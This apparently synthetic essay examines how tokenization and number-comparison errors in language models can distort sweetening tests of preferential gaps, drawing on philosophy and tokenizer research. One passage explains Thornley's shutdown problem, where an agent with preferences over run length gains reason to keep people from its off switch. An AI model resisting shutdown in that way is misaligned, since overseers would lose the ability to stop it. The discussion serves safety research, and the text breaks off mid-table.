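# Number errors in language models as a confound in sweetening tests of preference

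## The sweetening test and what it assumes about numbers

A sweetening test examines why an agent has no preference between two options. The agent may rate them exactly equal, or it may have no way of ranking them at all, and a single choice can't distinguish these cases. The experimenter therefore improves one option slightly (the improvement is the sweetener) and offers the choice again. An agent that rated the options equal should now pick the improved one, so if it still has no preference, it did not rate them equal.

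Philosophers developed this reasoning for human choosers, but it applies equally to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind current AI assistants. Researchers now measure these models' preferences by giving them thousands of either-or choices. Numbers are convenient sweeteners because an experimenter can change one slightly, such as from $50,000 to $50,250, and keep everything else the same. But language models make mistakes with numbers, and a model that fails to register the extra $250 will stick with its original choice for a reason unrelated to its preferences.

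### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one as an accountant at $50,000 a year and one as a clown at $45,000, and after careful thought she prefers neither. The accounting firm then raises its offer to $50,250. She prefers the new accounting offer to the old one, but she still has no preference between the accounting job and the clown job. The two original offers were therefore not equally good to her, because if they had been, anything better than one would also have been better than the other.

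Suppose A is the accounting job, B is the clown job, and A+ is the accounting job with the raise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry gives the general form of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. A is neither better nor worse than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B. Therefore A and B are not equally good either, and none of the three usual comparisons holds between them. Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument in 2002. The entry also cites a hint of it, for preferences, in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa, and a 1974 discussion by Ronald de Sousa. Joseph Raz's 1986 version concerns value: a slightly better career as a lawyer does not seem better than a career as a clarinettist, although neither career seemed better before the improvement.

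The main objection is that the argument mistakes vagueness for incomparability. Perhaps "better than" is too vague to settle how the two jobs compare, just as "bald" is too vague to settle whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Espinoza (2008) argued in *The small improvement argument* that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Johan Gustafsson agreed that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate, but he rejected Espinoza's version of the objection, in which the mere possibility of evaluative indeterminacy is enough. Gustafsson and Espinoza also argued that the two main premises of the preference version of the argument conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict.

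In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang rejects vagueness as the explanation. A speaker can settle whether a balding man counts as bald by stipulating that he does, but stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design doesn't settle whether it is.

These disputes are about what the wavering means, not about the premise that A+ is better than A. For a person reading a job offer, that premise is too obvious to need defending, but for a language model it is the premise that most needs defending.

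### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent's choices are observable, but whether it rates two options equal can't be observed directly. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has restated the distinction in terms of choices because he wants to use it in designing AI agents. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he looks for a way to build agents that neither resist nor seek being switched off, so he wants them to have no preference about how long they run. Indifference isn't enough, because an agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long run that earns $1 will prefer a long run that earns $2 to the short one, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the off switch. Thornley needs a lack of preference that persists when the stakes change in this way.

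Thornley defines an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) tightens these definitions slightly by equating preference with deterministic choice and lack of preference with stochastic choice, meaning choice with some randomness.

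An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it lacks a preference between them and every sweetening or souring (worsening) of either option would create one. It has a preferential gap if it lacks a preference and at least one sweetening or souring would not create one. The usual definitions of both terms rely on weak preference, roughly "at least as good as". Thornley avoids weak preference because it is complicated to define as a disposition to choose.

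His example of indifference is a choice between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each. Adding a bill to one envelope would make anyone prefer it, and removing a bill from it would make anyone prefer the other. His example of a gap is a choice between careers as an accountant and a clown. He suggests that for most people there is some pair of salaries, $m for accounting and $n for clowning, at which they prefer neither career and would still prefer neither if one salary rose or fell by a dollar.

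A gap can survive some changes to the options and not others. In the 2025 paper, Thornley imagines choosing at an ice-cream shop. On Monday it has pistachio and plain mint, and he picks unpredictably between them. On Tuesday the mint comes with chocolate chips, and he still picks unpredictably. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and he takes mint with chips over plain mint every time. But if the mint had raisins in it, he would choose the pistachio. His preferences are incomplete only locally, whereas the agents he wants to build would have a global gap between runs of different lengths, one that no improvement could close. So when a sweetener fails to create a preference, this shows at most that the gap is at least as wide as that sweetener.

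The argument depends on Wednesday's choice. Thornley defines a sweetening of Y as any option that the agent prefers to Y. An extra $250 therefore counts as a sweetening only if the agent reliably picks the job at $50,250 over the same job at $50,000, even if the experimenter regards the extra money as an improvement. If the agent does not, an unchanged choice between accounting and clowning is not evidence of anything.

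### Running the test on a language model

Simply asking a model whether it can decide may not replace the sweetening test. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a profile of preferences and tested them on comparisons that the profile left open. They almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they got every matched comparison right when the profile did determine the answer. The task used preferences stated in a prompt rather than the models' own, but the result suggests that a model with a preferential gap would be unlikely to report it.

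Experimenters force the model to choose between two options, repeat the trial many times and count the choices. A typical prompt, from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), describes two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk), and tells the model to reply with one of two letters and nothing else. In the job example, the model would choose repeatedly between accounting at $50,000 and clowning at $45,000. The fraction of trials in which it picks accounting is accounting's choice share. The experimenter then repeats the trials with accounting at $50,250. If the share is near one half in the first round and rises in the second, the model looks indifferent. If it is near one half in both, experimenters usually infer a preferential gap.

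A language model scores every token (a piece of text it handles as one unit) that could come next, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. When the answer is one of two letters, the odds between them depend only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50% each, and a gap of 0.5 gives about 62% against 38%.

Those figures hold when the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, equals 1. Buchanan and Foster show that the formula is mathematically the same as a standard model in economics, in which a person picks whichever option has the highest utility after some random noise is added. This fits awkwardly with Thornley's definitions. A sweetener that raises the share from 50% to 62% has had an effect, but the language model still chooses stochastically, so on a strict reading it still lacks a preference after the sweetening. To avoid finding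 gaps everywhere, an experimenter has to look for any reliable shift in the share, not only a jump to 100%.

The order of the options also needs to be controlled. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 models a choice between two identical portfolios, which an unbiased chooser would split evenly. Nine of the 12 models chose one of the two letters more than 95% of the time on average. Buchanan and Foster attribute this to position, since using other labels made no meaningful difference. An experimenter who showed the options in only one order would have recorded a strong preference between identical portfolios.

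The standard remedy is to show both orders of the options equally often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B. They ran 20 forced choices for each pair, ten in each order, and pooled them into one share. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, combined both orders with four wordings of the question and random labels for the options.

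Pooling gets the average right but can hide the effect of a small sweetener. Suppose a model's scores favor whichever option comes first by 3 points, and the sweetener is worth 0.5. Without the position effect, the sweetener would raise A's share from 50% to 62%. With it, the model picks A+ about 97% of the time when A+ comes first and about 8% of the time when it comes second, which pools to 52%. Twenty trials are far too few to detect a rise of two percentage points. Buchanan and Foster have a better correction for models whose scores are visible. They average the score gaps from the two orders instead of the shares, which cancels the position effect and recovers the full 0.5. With most commercial models, however, researchers see only the answers.

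Temperature can also hide a sweetener's effect. Ajayi and colleagues set it to 0, where a model in principle always outputs its highest-scoring token. Ten repeats in the same order then mostly give the same answer, and a sweetener that changes the scores but not which token scores highest doesn't change the share.

Even a balanced share is an average over many choices, which may not all come from the same ranking. Across seven models and four tasks, Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking with random noise could almost never account for the inconsistencies in the models' choices, and that a mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Suppose a model uses a ranking that puts accounting far above clowning half the time, and one that puts clowning far above accounting the other half. It would choose each job 50% of the time, and a $250 raise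 would not change that. On Thornley's definitions, this model has a preferential gap, provided that it reliably takes the higher salary when the two jobs are otherwise the same.

### The premise that the improvement registers

Every sweetening test tacitly assumes that the chooser recognizes A+ as better than A. The woman with two job offers knows that an extra $250 is a raise, even if she cares little about it. A model may not recognize the improvement. If "$50,250" affects its scores in the same way as "$50,000", the second round of the test only repeats the first, and the share stays at one half. A model that rated the two jobs exactly equal would then produce the result that experimenters interpret as a gap.

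The usual setup makes the premise harder for a model to meet than for a person. The woman heard the old figure and then the new one, but a model typically gets each question in a fresh session. Buchanan and Foster do this so that one prompt cannot contaminate the next. The prompt with $50,250 therefore contains neither the old $50,000 figure nor any sign that the salary was raised. The raise can affect the result only if the higher figure alone produces a slightly higher score for the accounting job.

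Some evidence suggests that models do register improvements. Buchanan and Foster included pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and after correction for position, all 12 models favored the better portfolio essentially every time. I would not rely much on this result as evidence about salaries, though.

It is weak evidence about salaries. The returns ran from 2% to 18% in one-point steps, and the standard deviations from 10% to 55% in five-point steps, so even neighboring values differed by more than 5% of their size. A raise from $50,000 to $50,250 is only 0.5%. The models also saw both portfolios side by side, whereas a model choosing between accounting at $50,250 and clowning at $45,000 doesn't see the original $50,000 salary.

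The extra $250 can fail to affect the recorded share of choices for four reasons. The tokenizer (the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens) may break "$50,250" into pieces that obscure its size. The model may rank the two figures wrongly or fail to tell them apart. It may rank the salaries correctly but give the difference no weight in judging the job. Finally, the difference may affect the scores, but position, temperature or a small number of trials may keep it from showing in the recorded share.

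Strictly, only the losses in splitting and comparing are number errors. A model that knows $50,250 is more than $50,000 but gives the raise no weight has made no arithmetic mistake. But for that model the raise is not a sweetening in Thornley's sense, so its unchanged choice between accounting and clowning is no better evidence of a preferential gap than a choice caused by a number error.

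## How tokenizers split numbers and how that affects arithmetic

A tokenizer splits "$50,250" into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. For each ID, the language model looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, so it never receives the characters themselves. The IDs have no useful order, so if 249 and 250 are both tokens, the model has to learn from its training text that 250 is larger. An extra $250 therefore changes one or more of the tokens the model receives, and the tokenizer determines which ones.

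### From digits to tokens

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Before any merging, a fixed pattern cuts the text into pieces, and merges cannot cross these cuts. Tokenizers split numbers differently mainly because their patterns treat digits differently.

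In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the pattern kept each run of digits together, and the merges determined how it was split. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* explains that frequent numbers became single tokens and rarer ones broke at irregular places. GPT-2 splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1. A one-dollar raise could therefore change every token in a salary, and an experimenter could predict this only by running the tokenizer. Later developers mostly wrote explicit rules for digits.

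The simplest rule gives every digit its own token, so 1234567 becomes seven tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models as using this rule. *MOMATUNE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V2.

Another rule splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The vocabulary then has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. *tiktoken 3.5.1* (Docs.rs), a software library that reproduces several companies' tokenizers, applies this pattern to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. GPT-5 groups digits the same way.

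Splitting 1234567 into groups of three digits from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, the same groups that commas mark. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose tokenizer splits numbers this way so that a three-digit token always lines up with the ones, thousands or millions.

*IGC* (2025) points out that when Llama 3.1 splits a number into three-digit tokens from the left, the fourth digit always falls in the second token, but its place value depends on the length of the whole number. The numbers 5000, 50000 and 500000 all start with the token 500, and only the later tokens distinguish them. Splitting from the right removes part of this ambiguity because the last token always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, but a leading 50 can still begin 50 thousand or 50 million. Single-digit tokens have the same problem, since the model can't tell the place value of the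 5 in 50000 until it has read the zeros.

A three-digit token also hides its individual digits, although a model can learn them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, recovered the last digit of single-token numbers (their remainder when divided by 10) almost perfectly from GPT-2's embeddings. Models may not learn this when tokens are much longer. In an experiment on six-digit addition, a model that read numbers in three-digit groups learned to represent such remainders, but a model that read most six-digit numbers as single tokens did not.

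How commercial models split numbers is partly guesswork. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, used Anthropic's token-counting service to show that Claude Opus 4.1 uses one token for every three digits, rounded up. The count is the same whether the digits are grouped from the left or from the right, so it doesn't settle the direction. Hugging Face mentions a rumor that Claude groups from the right.

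Public documentation can conflict. Docs.rs lists the three-digit pattern for Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, while *TokSuite* (2025) lists Tekken, along with Qwen 3, among the tokenizers that split numbers. An experimenter with access to the model's own tokenizer should run it on the exact prompt.

### The same increase under different rules

The table shows three pairs of numbers, with spaces marking token boundaries. The second number in each pair is larger. Numbers that are sometimes written with a comma appear both with and without one, because all three rules treat a comma as a separate token.

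| Increase | One digit per token | Up to three, from the left | Up to three, from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 to 1000 | 9 9 9 to 1 0 0 0 | 999 to 100 0 | 999 to 1 000 |
| 999 to 1,000 | 9 9 9 to 1 , 0 0 0 | 999 to 1 , 000 | 999 to 1 , 000 |
| 50000 to 50250 | 5 0 0 0 0 to 5 0 2 5 0 | 500 00 to 502 50 | 50 000 to 50 250 |
| 50,000 to 50,250 | 5 0 , 0 0 0 to 5 0 , 2 5 0 | 50 , 000 to 50 , 250 | 50 , 000 to 50 , 250 |
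| 9.11 to 9.9 | 9 . 1 1 to 9 . 9 | 9 . 11 to 9 . 9 | 9 . 11 to 9 . 9 |

Going from 999 to 1,000 adds tokens under every rule, though the increase is only one. The $250 raise never changes the number of tokens. If the number is written with a comma, or the tokenizer groups digits from the right, only the last token changes. If there is no comma and the tokenizer groups from the left, both tokens change, because the first one includes the hundreds digit. If each digit is its own token, only the third and fourth change.

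If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, 9.9 has fewer tokens than 9.11, even though it is larger. If it splits them into groups of up to three digits, both have the same number of tokens, but the last token is 11 in 9.11 and only 9 in 9.9. This may contribute to the well-known error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9.

The number of tokens a raise changes depends on the starting salary as well as the size of the raise. Under all three rules, a $5 raise on 50000 changes only the last token, while a $1 raise on 49999 changes every token because every digit changes. For a model that groups from the left, a $250 raise on 50000 changes both tokens, but the same raise on 150000 changes only the second, from 000 to 250.

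For digits after a decimal point, it is better to count groups of three from the left than from the right. Counting from the right would keep 271 together in 4.271 but split the decimal digits of 4.2715 into 2 and 715, so one extra digit at the end moves the boundary. Counting from the left splits them into 271 and 5, which keeps the tenths, hundredths and thousandths together.

These differences in form affect a model's internal states. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between representations of numbers within each of six models, for the ranges 4 to 20 and 70 to 130. A logarithmic scale fitted these distances better when Cacioli added a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100, at every main layer of all six models.

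Llama 3's representations jump between 9 and 10 even though it encodes each as a single token, so a change in the number of digits seems to be enough to cause the jump. Cacioli tested only models of up to about 9 billion parameters and no numbers near 1,000. Still, a raise from $999 to $1,000 may well change a model's representations more than a raise from $998 to $999, for reasons unrelated to money.

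### What addition reveals

Researchers have studied how number splitting affects models mostly through arithmetic, where every question has a right answer. Hugging Face trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters from scratch on the same data, changing little besides the tokenizer, then tested them on arithmetic problems with five worked examples.

| Digits in the problem | GPT-2 style | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
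|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

One of Hugging Face's examples, 3789 + 8791, shows why grouping digits from the left makes addition harder. Grouping from the left splits 3789 into 378 and 9, and 8791 into 879 and 1. The answer, 12580, splits into 125 and 80, and the 80 depends on digits from all four input tokens. Grouping from the right splits 3789 into 3 and 789, and 8791 into 8 and 791. The last groups add to 1580, which gives the token 580 and a carry of 1, and 3 + 8 + 1 gives the token 12. Each token of the answer then depends only on the matching input tokens and at most one carry.

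Changing how numbers are split can also improve arithmetic in a model that is already trained. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) used commas to make an OpenAI chat model read digits in groups from the right, and accuracy with eight worked examples rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Hugging Face regrouped Llama 3's digits from the right without retraining, and average accuracy on addition rose from about 70% to 79%, with no significant change for subtraction, multiplication or division. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports a 33% improvement on arithmetic with large numbers from the same kind of regrouping.

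Commas don't help every model, though. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did at least as well with formatted numbers as with plain ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly when expressions contained formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to use single-digit tokens, so a comma would add a token without regrouping the digits, but according to the study this can't fully explain the drop.

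*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) offers two measures that could replace such case-by-case descriptions. One scores how closely a tokenizer's splits match the thousands groups marked by commas. The other scores how many different ways the tokenizer splits numbers of the same length. This second score would be high for GPT-2 and zero for a tokenizer that follows a strict rule. In pretraining experiments that varied only the tokenizer, measures of how it handled digits and line breaks correlated with task accuracy.

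The most detailed evidence on large commercial models comes from Bie and colleagues. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model to reply with only the sum. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemma 3 and several versions of Gemini 2.5. Most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini could run code. Newer models have since replaced these and probably add better.

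Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's. One was a wrong carry where a column of digits summed to 9 or 10. The other was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. For example, shifting 555555 one place to the left before adding 123456 gives 5679006.

GPT-5 made mostly misalignment errors, and it made fewer of them when the length was divisible by three, which is when all its number tokens hold three digits. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits, while the models with single-digit tokens showed no such pattern. The typical size of the shift also suggests that tokenization is involved. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted by three digits and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which is one full token in each case.

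Yet the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce these errors, and that mixing tokens of different lengths undoes part of the benefit. This seems to contradict Hugging Face's result, where single-digit tokens were clearly more accurate on numbers with three or more digits. But Hugging Face compared small models that differed in little besides their tokenizers, and counted every wrong answer on short problems. Bie and colleagues compared one type of error across different companies' products, on numbers of up to 100 digits, so Gemini may misalign more for reasons unrelated to its tokenizer. Hugging Face has better evidence of a tokenizer's effects, at least in small models.

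Neither study provides much evidence about five-digit salaries. The check for misalignment requires the first six digits of an answer to match a shifted sum, so it can't detect misalignment in a shorter answer. GPT-5's periodic pattern is also clearest with long numbers. Sweetening tests don't require addition, either.

### Reading a number and writing one

In most sweetening tests, the model reads numbers and answers with a letter, but in arithmetic it also has to write a number. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) argues that most of the tokenizer's effect on arithmetic comes from this writing step. A model trains by predicting one token at a time. If 578 is a single token, the model has to get all three digits right at once, and an error doesn't show which digit was wrong. If each digit is its own token, the model gets a separate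 correction for each one.

Existing models use the same tokenizer for input and output, so Baeumel and colleagues trained small models on three-digit addition with all four combinations of single-digit and whole-number tokens. They wrote the digits in reverse order so that each carry was available when it was needed. Models that output single digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that output whole numbers often failed to converge, whichever input format they used.

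The accuracy of the best versions fits the argument less well. Models that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%, against 85.3% for models that read and wrote whole numbers. Models that read whole numbers and wrote digits reached 98.6%. So how a model reads numbers also seems to affect its accuracy, at least when it writes whole numbers.

If Baeumel and colleagues are broadly right, the large differences in arithmetic accuracy overstate how much a tokenizer affects a model that only has to read a salary, though their results don't show that it has no effect. The output tokens used in training also affected the small models' internal representations. Models that wrote whole numbers represented all three digits of the answer before starting to write, while models that wrote single digits represented mainly the next digit.

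Baeumel and colleagues also examined whether researchers allow for tokenization when they compare models. They collected 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 stated how the tested models split numbers. The other 109 did not, and 83 of those compared models that split numbers into single digits with models that use larger groups. Another 20 tested models of only one kind, and for six papers the tokenizers were unknown. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on any particular comparison may be small, and they can't estimate it.

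Lyu and colleagues measured whether a model's internal state changes more when an important digit changes than when an unimportant one does, which is closer to what a sweetening test needs. They took 200 records from a physics dataset and edited either the first or the fourth significant digit of a value. Changing 0.4271 to 0.5271 raises it by 23.4%, and changing it to 0.4272 raises it by 0.0234%, a thousandth as much. Each edit replaces exactly one token, whether the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits or groups of three. They measured how far the edit moved the model's final internal state, averaged over the whole record.

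| Model | Splitting rule | First-digit movement divided by fourth-digit movement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single digits | 2.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | Single digits | 2.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Single digits | 1.65 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Single digits | 1.12 |
| phi-4 | Groups of up to three | 1.94 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Groups of up to three | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Groups of up to three | 1.51 |

Changing the first digit moved the internal state at most about twice as far as changing the fourth, and in Gemma-4-12B barely further. Results for the two splitting rules overlap completely. Lyu and colleagues don't expect the ratio of these distances to reach 1,000, and a low ratio doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because averaging over a long record could blur a distinction that the model still uses when it answers a question. All seven models are also fairly small.

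A ratio near 1 means that a small raise moves the model's state about as far as a large one, not that the model ignores small raises. By this measure, going from $50,000 to $50,250 might change the state nearly as much as going from $50,000 to $60,000. The distance doesn't measure whether the change makes the job look better. A sweetener could therefore affect a model's choices too much as easily as too little, or push them in the wrong direction.

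Training can improve the ratio without a new tokenizer. When Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further on numerical records, its ratio rose from 2.08 to 13.83, and to 17.82 when they also shuffled the order of the fields. So tokenization alone can't account for the weak separation in the original model.

### Proposed encodings

Some researchers want to change how models receive numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, represent any number as one token built from the binary format that computers use for decimals, and small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, would label each group of three digits with its size, so that 100400 becomes 100k and 400, but leaves testing to future work.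 Among the earlier proposals Chetverina reviews, xVal encodes a number as a continuous quantity and loses its exact digits, NumeroLogic puts the number of digits before the number, and Number Token Loss keeps the tokens but changes training so that it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. An experimenter studying an existing model's preferences can't use most of these methods because they require new training.

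### Consequences for a sweetening test

Suppose an experimenter offers GPT-5 and Qwen 3 the accounting job at a salary of 50000 and then 50250, written without commas. GPT-5's tokenizer splits each salary into two tokens, both of which change, while Qwen 3's splits it into five, of which two change. If GPT-5 then chooses accounting more often and Qwen 3 still chooses it half the time, the experimenter might conclude that GPT-5 was indifferent and Qwen 3 has a preferential gap. But the tokenizers gave the models different inputs, which may explain part of the difference in their choices. Adding a comma would leave GPT-5 with only one changed token, so formatting can also affect the comparison.

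The way a model splits numbers can also change between versions. Llama moved from single digits to groups of three between its second and third generations, and DeepSeek did the same between V2 and V3. Anthropic introduced an updated tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, but a blogger's test in *opus 4.7* (2026) found that digits took the same number of tokens as in Opus 4.6. An experimenter who repeats an old test on a new model should check whether the splitting has changed before attributing a different result to different preferences.

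Choosing models with a particular tokenizer wouldn't solve the problem. Splitting numbers into single digits did best in Hugging Face's controlled comparison, but the large models that do this made more alignment errors in long sums, and Lyu and colleagues found weak separation between digits under both rules. Grouping digits from the right works well for whole numbers but can split decimals badly. A tokenizer can make a salary easier or harder for a model to interpret, but it can't guarantee that the model will treat 50,250 as more than 50,000.

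## Errors in judging which of two numbers is larger

The most direct way to check whether a model treats 50,250 as more than 50,000 is to ask it which is larger. Even small models seem to get this right when both numbers are ordinary whole numbers. But some models fail on decimals, and many small ones fail when the two numbers use different notations, especially if the numbers are close in value.

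### The 9.11 and 9.9 question

In July 2024, the Chinese outlet Yicai found that several leading chatbots failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. According to TechNode, a technology news site, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao all had trouble with the comparison. Baidu's chatbot got it right by comparing the fractional parts, and Tencent's by subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 and getting a negative number.

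The error became a standard example of how badly language models handle numbers. Ni (2026) still describes it in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* as one that state-of-the-art models frequently make, but that is out of date. In *Which number is larger?*, the AI company Opper polled about 50 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 41 of the 48 votes were for 9.9. The wrong votes came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM 4.7 Flash and Mistral Small, which appears twice with opposite answers. Most of these models are old, small or both, but small size alone doesn't cause the error, since GPT-5 Nano and Ministral 3B answered correctly.

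A later poll, Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, included GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, and all four were right. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models released since then are unlikely to do worse. But each model in these polls gave only one answer, which is too few to detect an error rate of a few percent. The models also explained their answers, so the polls don't show how they would do if they had to reply with a single letter, as most preference tests require.

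Recent models still make comparison errors on long numbers. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on numbers of increasing length and recorded how long the numbers could get before accuracy fell below 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 90% on much longer decimals than the other two did, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Salaries and prices are short enough that this limit probably doesn't matter.

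Ni's results also suggest that a model can be good at isolated comparisons and still handle numbers badly in context. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on questions about long lists of numbers, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 33.9%. Ni's paper still contains a note to verify one of its references, so I treat the exact figures with some caution.

### Why some models choose 9.11

The most common explanation is tokenization. If the tokenizer encodes 11 as one token, a model that compares only the last tokens of 9.11 and 9.9 will pick 9.11 as the larger number, because 11 is larger than 9.

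Another explanation is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in a lot of text. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, September 11 is later than September 9, and section 9.11 of a book follows section 9.9. A model may have learned this order from its training text and applied it to a question about decimals.

Researchers often attribute these errors to tokenization without testing that explanation. Chetverina attributes the weakness largely to tokenization, but does so in an introduction, to motivate a new tokenizer. Ni describes the model as comparing the final tokens, but reports no experiment that changes only the tokens. Ni also argues that the three companies' models fail at different lengths because their tokenizers differ, but those models also differ in training data, size and many other respects.

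Changing the wording of the question can fix the error without changing how the tokenizer splits the numbers. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi answered correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value". This fits the idea that the models had been reading 9.11 as something other than a decimal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the users added the phrase after a wrong answer, and a chatbot may change its answer just because the user seems dissatisfied.

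Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested wording more systematically by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger in three prompt formats. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format, wrong 95% of the time in its official chat format, and right every time in a plainer format. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but at temperature 0, so the repeats add little. The paper is also inconsistent about which format works, because its appendix gives a question-and-answer prompt as the one that succeeds. In either case, the answer seems to have depended on the format.

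Sandoval then tried four other pairs, and these are a problem for both explanations.

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct |
| 7.9 and 7.85 | Correct | Correct |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong |

Llama 3's tokenizer keeps up to three digits together, so in every pair the smaller number ends in the larger token. If the model compared only the last tokens, it would get all five pairs wrong. The version-number explanation fails because it also predicts errors on all five pairs, since version 8.12 comes after version 8.7. Frequent references to the September 11 attacks might make 9.11 special, but that wouldn't explain the error with 10.11. Sandoval suggests that numbers starting with 10 are tokenized differently, but Cacioli's list of token IDs doesn't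 support this, because Llama 3 has a single token for 10, as it does for 9.

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. When Sandoval copied its output at layer 10 from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one, the model answered correctly every time. Copying in the other direction produced the error. So the model could process the same two numbers correctly or incorrectly, depending on the text around them. But the repair didn't work for 10.9 and 10.11, so it may be specific to one pair of numbers in one model.

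Some evidence also suggests that the error doesn't require a token for 11. Gemma models split numbers into single digits, yet Sandoval reports that two small Gemma models chose 9.11 in 80% and 85% of runs before instruction training and in 5% and 10% after it, though the tokenizer presumably stayed the same. I wouldn't put much weight on these figures, because Sandoval says each model ran ten times, and ten runs can't produce a rate of 85% or 5%.

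Tokenization may contribute to the error but can't fully explain it. A better experiment would change how one model splits 9.11 into tokens without changing the text, and separately label the same numbers as prices or as software versions. A preference test can more easily avoid the problem by writing 9.90 instead of 9.9. Then the larger number also has the larger last token, and a model that reads the numbers as versions still gets the order right.

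### Numbers in different notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied a comparison that is harder for models, such as whether 5.7 × 10^2 or 580 is larger. They generated pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. Each prompt contained one solved example before the question. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

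Yuchi and colleagues tested whether models could pick the larger of two numbers. When the numbers were in different notations, GPT-4.1 was right 94.19% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 92.12%, and seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters between 50% and 70%. When both numbers used the same notation, accuracy was 100%, but the paper reports this only in a footnote and doesn't describe the numbers involved. They can't have included many pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 if Sandoval is right that Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies tested, gets such pairs wrong.

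Yuchi and colleagues then checked whether the open models contained the right answer internally. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which number was larger from a model's hidden state, which is the set of activations it computes at a given token and layer. They used the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

| Model | How it splits numbers | Correct answers | Probe accuracy |
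|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Single digits | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Single digits | 64.2% | 97.4% |
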